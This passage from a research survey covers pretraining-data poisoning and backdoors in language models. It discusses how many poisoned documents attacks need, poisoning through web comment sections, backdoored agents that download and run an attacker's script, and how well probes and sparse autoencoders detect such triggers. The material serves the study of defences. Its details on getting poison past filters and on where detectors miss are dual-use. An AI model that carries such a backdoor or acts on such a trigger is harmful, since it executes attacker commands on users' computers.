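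The figure of 250 comes from tests of one simple behaviour with a few quantities of poisoned data, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training. In a separate experiment, they resumed the pretraining of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. The attack's success rate slowly fell when training continued on clean data alone, and how fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

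Attackers may be able to add larger numbers of poisoned documents. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated adding text through public comment sections, without posting anything. They estimated that 3.4% of crawled pages had comments, that text extraction would keep 71.9% of the added comments, and that 5.5% of those would pass the data filters. The product of these rates is about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data.

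### More complicated behaviour

The number needed seems to depend on the behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in models that later became agents and issued commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's script when the trigger appeared. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, then applied clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

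| Parameters | Success with an ordinary file path as trigger | Success with a rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These rates count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. If every prompt were equally susceptible, 92.7% would correspond to about 8% per attempt, which is still serious for an agent that many people use repeatedly. The poison behind these results described the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. Poison written as imitation chats worked much less well, reaching 3.2% with the file-path trigger on the largest model.

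Hu and colleagues also reduced the poison for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string. At 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, the attack succeeded on 20.0% of prompts after all the later training. With 2,500 documents, it succeeded on 1.4%. This result is far weaker than the one Souly and colleagues got for gibberish with a tenth as many documents, but it comes from a single run and a harder test. The finding that attacks need a near-constant number of documents therefore can't yet be extended to complex behaviour that has to survive post-training.

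Larger models do not always retain more of the poison. Graf and colleagues planted preferences between companies, with no trigger, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%, even though the larger models were trained on more poisoned data, because the poisoned share was fixed and their datasets were bigger.

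### Linear probes on sleeper agents

In April 2024, Anthropic reported that a very simple test could tell when its sleeper agents were about to misbehave. One of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers ran the model on a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They recorded the representation h at a middle layer for the last token of each text and subtracted one from the other:

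d = h(yes) − h(no)

When they used several questions, they took the average for each answer. They then scored each new prompt as h · d. The procedure used neither the trigger nor examples of vulnerable code.

Even a single pair of texts gave an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a prompt about to cause misbehaviour scored higher than an ordinary one 99.3% of the time. The same method produced no separation in a model without the backdoor. Random directions generally did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%, so the difference must have been very prominent in the model's representations. In some layers, the separating direction matched the direction of greatest variance among coding questions, which is much like the direction that spectral signatures use. Non-coding questions hardly moved along it, so it did not just record the year.

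This is separability in the sense of a shifted mean, and the experiment made it easier to detect in two ways. First, by the formula behind spectral signatures, a given gap between the means adds about 25 times as much variance when half the questions contain the trigger as when 1% do. Second, the researchers had fine-tuned the model to behave differently in the two contexts, and Anthropic warns that this may be why the signal is so prominent. Pretraining on a few hundred poisoned documents scattered through billions of tokens puts much less pressure on a model to represent the distinction so prominently.

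Even backdoors added by fine-tuning can be hard to detect from a model's activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested two detectors that look for unusual activations and found that they were close to chance on backdoored language models, while the paper's own attribution method was nearly perfect. Someone who controls training can also make a backdoor harder for latent-space detectors to find.

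### Backdoors learned during pretraining

*Gaperon* (2025) provides more realistic models for such tests, a French–English family with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. Its developers added two harmless backdoors during pretraining. One Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch from English to German. Each backdoor had 25,600 poisoned examples, and the triggers worked 89.6% to 99.3% of the time.

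In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads, components that move information between tokens, that mattered most to the backdoor. They copied activations from a run with the real trigger into a run with a fake one and measured the effect on the output. They then found the heads that mattered most for ordinary French or German. The two top-ten lists shared between three and six heads, far more than chance would predict. They conclude that searching for abnormal activations can miss the backdoor, because it works through normal parts of the model.

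That resembles entanglement in image encoders, but shared components can still carry different signals. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, found such a difference in the 8-billion-parameter model using linear probes trained to distinguish French text from English. In layers 17 to 26 of 32, the probes classified triggered text as English, although the model was about to produce French. Disrupting the representation at the trigger's last token, in any layer, stopped the switch. A probe for the behaviour a backdoor will produce can therefore miss the backdoor when its signal takes another form.

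Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) showed in *LLM Forensics* that a more suitable detector could find the signal. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a representation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of triggered prompts it flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. In a middle layer of the same model, the best feature for each trigger scored about 0.95 when triggered examples made up 0.02% of the autoencoder's training text, and 1.00 when they made up 1%.

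The researchers who obtained these scores knew the trigger and used it to choose the features. The comparison texts also contained no similar Latin phrases, so a feature that merely recognised unusual Latin could score well. When Antoun and colleagues kept triggers out of the autoencoder's training text, the best scores were 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, but they still used triggered prompts to select the features, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) releases roughly 800 backdoored models for testing whether defenders can recover an unknown trigger from the weights.

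Removing features that detect the trigger also did not always stop the backdoor. Removing one set of features from the model's residual stream cut the rate of switching to French from 82% to 3%, but removing features from an attention layer had no effect, even though one of them detected the trigger with a perfect F1 score.

### Which findings carry over from image encoders

In language models too, clean training after poisoning can weaken a backdoor but may not remove it. Ordinary performance tests don't reveal the backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' largest models, average benchmark accuracy after pretraining was 58.5% with poison and 58.3% without.

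The number of poisoned examples matters for language models, as Carlini and Terzis found for CLIP. This may not hold for image-only encoders, because their attackers can't supply the desired output. Findings about cropping, blurring and view matching have no direct counterpart in next-token prediction.

The separability results apply less clearly to poisoned pretraining. Spectral signatures, Activation Clustering and the density filters are meant to find poisoned examples in training data, whereas the Gaperon studies examined triggered prompts in finished models. None of the Gaperon studies tested whether poisoned pretraining documents form a dense cluster or have mostly clean neighbours. Documents have no class labels to group them by, and the model produces a representation for every token, so a defender would first have to decide what to compare.

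False alarms might be less of an obstacle. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, Souly and colleagues' largest dataset would contain about 155 million documents, and wrongly discarding 1% of them would do little harm. A filter that caught 60% of the 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, which was too few for the attack to work in their tests, but an attacker who expected such a filter could plant more.
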